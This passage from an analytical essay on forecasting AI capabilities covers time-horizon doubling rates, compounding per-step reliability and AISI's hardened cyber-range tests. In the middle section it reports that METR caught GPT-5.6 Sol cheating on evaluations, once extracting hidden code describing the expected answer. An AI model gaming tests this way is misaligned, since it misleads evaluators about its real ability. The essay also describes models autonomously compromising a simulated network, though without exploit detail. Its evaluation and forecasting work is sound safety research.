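where t is the time a human expert needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, within five years AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Progress has been faster than that. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. METR's latest update is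 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information, the update shows leading models finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and reaching 40 hours, a work week, would take 4.1 more doublings.

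| Doubling time | When the horizon would reach 40 hours |
|---|---|
| 7 months, the long-run trend | January 2028 |
| 4.4 months, the pace in 2025 | February 2027 |
| 3.6 months, the pace known in November 2026 | November 2026 |

A forecaster using the long-run trend would have been more than a year late, while one using the 2025 pace, which was already known that August, would have been off by only about three months. METR's original report had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate rested on six data points. Forecasters who knew about the ambiguity still guessed low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made at the start of 2026, which put the median horizon for the end of that year at 24 hours, above the somewhat less than 20 hours implied by the long-run trend.

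METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the November update added longer ones. METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

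The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster could easily mistake rapid progress from 3 to 30 minutes for a sudden gain in ability.

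### Whether the jumps are real

A developer worried about one dangerous capability needs forecasts for a few specific tasks, and an average over a hundred tasks may hide a jump in any of them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing scoring creates such jumps. They start from the loss, which falls smoothly as a power of scale. If the loss per token is L, the model gets a token right with probability about e^(−L), and all n tokens of an answer right with probability about e^(−nL). When n is large, a gradual fall in L can make success appear sudden.

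The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent carrying out a plan. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and every one must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability 0.90, the whole attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. At 0.99 per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. An agent that stopped at its first failure would complete an average of about 9 steps at 0.90 and 39 at 0.99, so counting completed steps would reveal progress that doesn't show up in the all-or-nothing score.

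For a dangerous capability, though, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an intruder who fails at the last step may gain little. A jump in that score can therefore be dangerous even if it is an artefact. Forecasters can extrapolate per-step reliability, which changes more smoothly, but small errors in that forecast produce large errors in the predicted chance of success. If a developer forecasts 97% reliability per step and the model reaches 98%, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 36% instead of 22%.

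Scoring can't explain the changes that Lubana and colleagues observed, because the loss on each task dropped too. The power law describes a loss averaged over many kinds of token, and the loss on a single kind need not follow it. If thousands of regularities each cause an abrupt drop at a different time, the average can still fall smoothly. Lubana and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies, by Chen and colleagues and Du and colleagues, that found sudden improvements on continuous measures. Some jumps are real changes in what a model has learned and others come from multiplying probabilities, so a forecaster has to work out which kind a given capability involves.

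METR's results are weak evidence that more than compounding is involved. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 were equally reliable at every step of every task, it would have similar success rates on tasks of similar length. Some tasks evidently need something that GPT-5 lacked, and a successor that had it could always solve tasks that GPT-5 never solved, even while the overall trend stayed smooth.

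### Breaking into a hardened network

A recent test of cyber capability produced such a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can carry out attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

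The models started with network access but no login credentials for the company's domains, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. They ran experiments on the defended services and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI responding to intrusions. One Windows security feature was off, the software lacked recent patches, and the network was much smaller and tidier than a real company's. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. These conditions make the result weaker evidence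 about attacks on real companies. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, they do little to explain the contrast between the models.

Published trends pointed to rapid progress in AI cyber capabilities, but none predicted how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would perform. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, rather than the 50% METR uses. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's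 trends.

By AISI's own figures, extrapolating from past doubling times would have predicted an 8-hour horizon well over a year too late. AISI estimated the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached 8 hours around August 2027, and at 8 months per doubling, around the start of 2029. But by about spring 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the suite's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough because it starts from one model and relies on only six tasks.

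After that, the suite could no longer support a forecast. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the best models had nearly reached the limit of what it could measure. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. AISI had warned that its curve was not a prediction and did not show when a model would reach a given threshold. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the test, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

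Other tests of the same two OpenAI models showed less abrupt gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests that include finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category.

Compounding would produce this pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking into Zero Energy takes 50 steps and that GPT-5.6 Sol made ten attempts. At the 95% confidence level, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, or 97.3% reliability per step. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a success rate as low as 78%, or 99.5% reliability per step. A fall in the error rate from 2.7% to 0.5% per step could therefore account for the change from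 no successes to only successes.

The results fit a newly learned skill equally well. Consider an agent that fails one step in ten and then learns to notice each failure and try again, with the same chance of success. It then fails one step in a hundred, and that alone raises its success rate on a 50-step attack from 0.5% to 61%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A model that learned to recover from errors would improve at many tasks at once, as the percolation paper's definition of emergence requires, and the improvement would show up as compounding reliability.

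Counting completed steps can help separate the explanations. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, an earlier 32-step range, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 runs. If every step were equally reliable and each run ended at its first failure, that success rate would imply an average of about 18 steps. The failed runs got further than this model predicts, perhaps because a few later steps were especially hard, though ten runs are too few to tell.

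Zero Energy has no planted route and so no obvious list of steps. But AISI could start GPT-5.6 Sol at different points along the routes that the newer models found. If it nearly always passed each stage, the compounding of small failure rates would explain its earlier failures. Repeated failure at one stage would suggest that it lacked a specific ability.

### What a percolation-style forecast would require

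To predict this ability the way Lubana and colleagues predicted the learning of descriptive constraints, a developer would have to complete six steps, each of which has an unsolved problem.

1. Name the shared regularity. Lubana and colleagues wrote theirs into the language, while a developer would have to guess. AISI sees cyber ability increasingly as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. "Autonomy" is too broad to represent as a network of links. Working out why a program failed is a narrower candidate, but nobody has shown that network intrusion depends on it in the required way.

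2. Build a test for it. The test must detect the regularity before the dangerous capability appears, and it must work on small models as well as large ones. Short debugging exercises might do. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a score can rise without the intended skill.

3. Vary the data in small runs. The developer needs a counterpart to the number of properties, perhaps the number of different kinds of fault in the training text. The models must be cheap enough to train many times and capable enough to learn the regularity. Small models can't break into hardened networks, so these runs could reveal only when the regularity appears.

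4. Fit the scaling exponent. This takes a wide range of data sets and a fixed rule for locating each transition. The exponent for the regularity may not apply to the task, as the results for unscrambling showed.

5. Calibrate the forecast. At least one transition in a comparable large model must fix the starting point. For a dangerous capability, that first transition is the event the developer wanted to predict. A harmless ability that depends on the same regularity could stand in for it, provided the guess in the first step was right.

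6. Extrapolate. With 100 times as many kinds of fault, an exponent of 0.5 means 10 times as much training, while 0.85 means 50 times as much. The developer must then turn an amount of training into a date.

The third step is especially hard for abilities that models gain through reinforcement learning, which has no fixed set of links to count. Small runs would have to reproduce both the original training text and this later training.

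Some gains need no further training. AISI used budgets of up to 100 million tokens on its earlier ranges and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Better tools or human guidance could also improve the results on Zero Energy. A model could therefore become dangerous after its weights are fixed, and the percolation formula has no term for this. Testers can include such gains in a trend by letting models use better tools and larger budgets, but this makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

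### What developers have to forecast

The EU's code of practice asks signatories for a justified estimate of when they will reach a higher risk tier. For cyber capability, extrapolating the trend in release dates is currently the only one of these methods that gives a date. Its record is a reason to give a wide range, with more room for early arrival than the fitted curve suggests. The percolation model could support at most part of the justification, for instance by giving a reason to expect that more varied data will require more training.

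The code's trigger points call for extra tests at fixed amounts of training time or compute, so they are useful even when the estimate of the transition is wrong. The tests have to be frequent, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon more than triples in half a year. Testing also has to continue between releases, since a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved an AISI range that no model had completed before.

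OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. While Astra was still an upcoming model, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security.

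OpenAI could therefore act before it had proof, but it needed a trained model to test. Tests just before release leave little time to respond. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November 2026, and OpenAI released the model about a week later.
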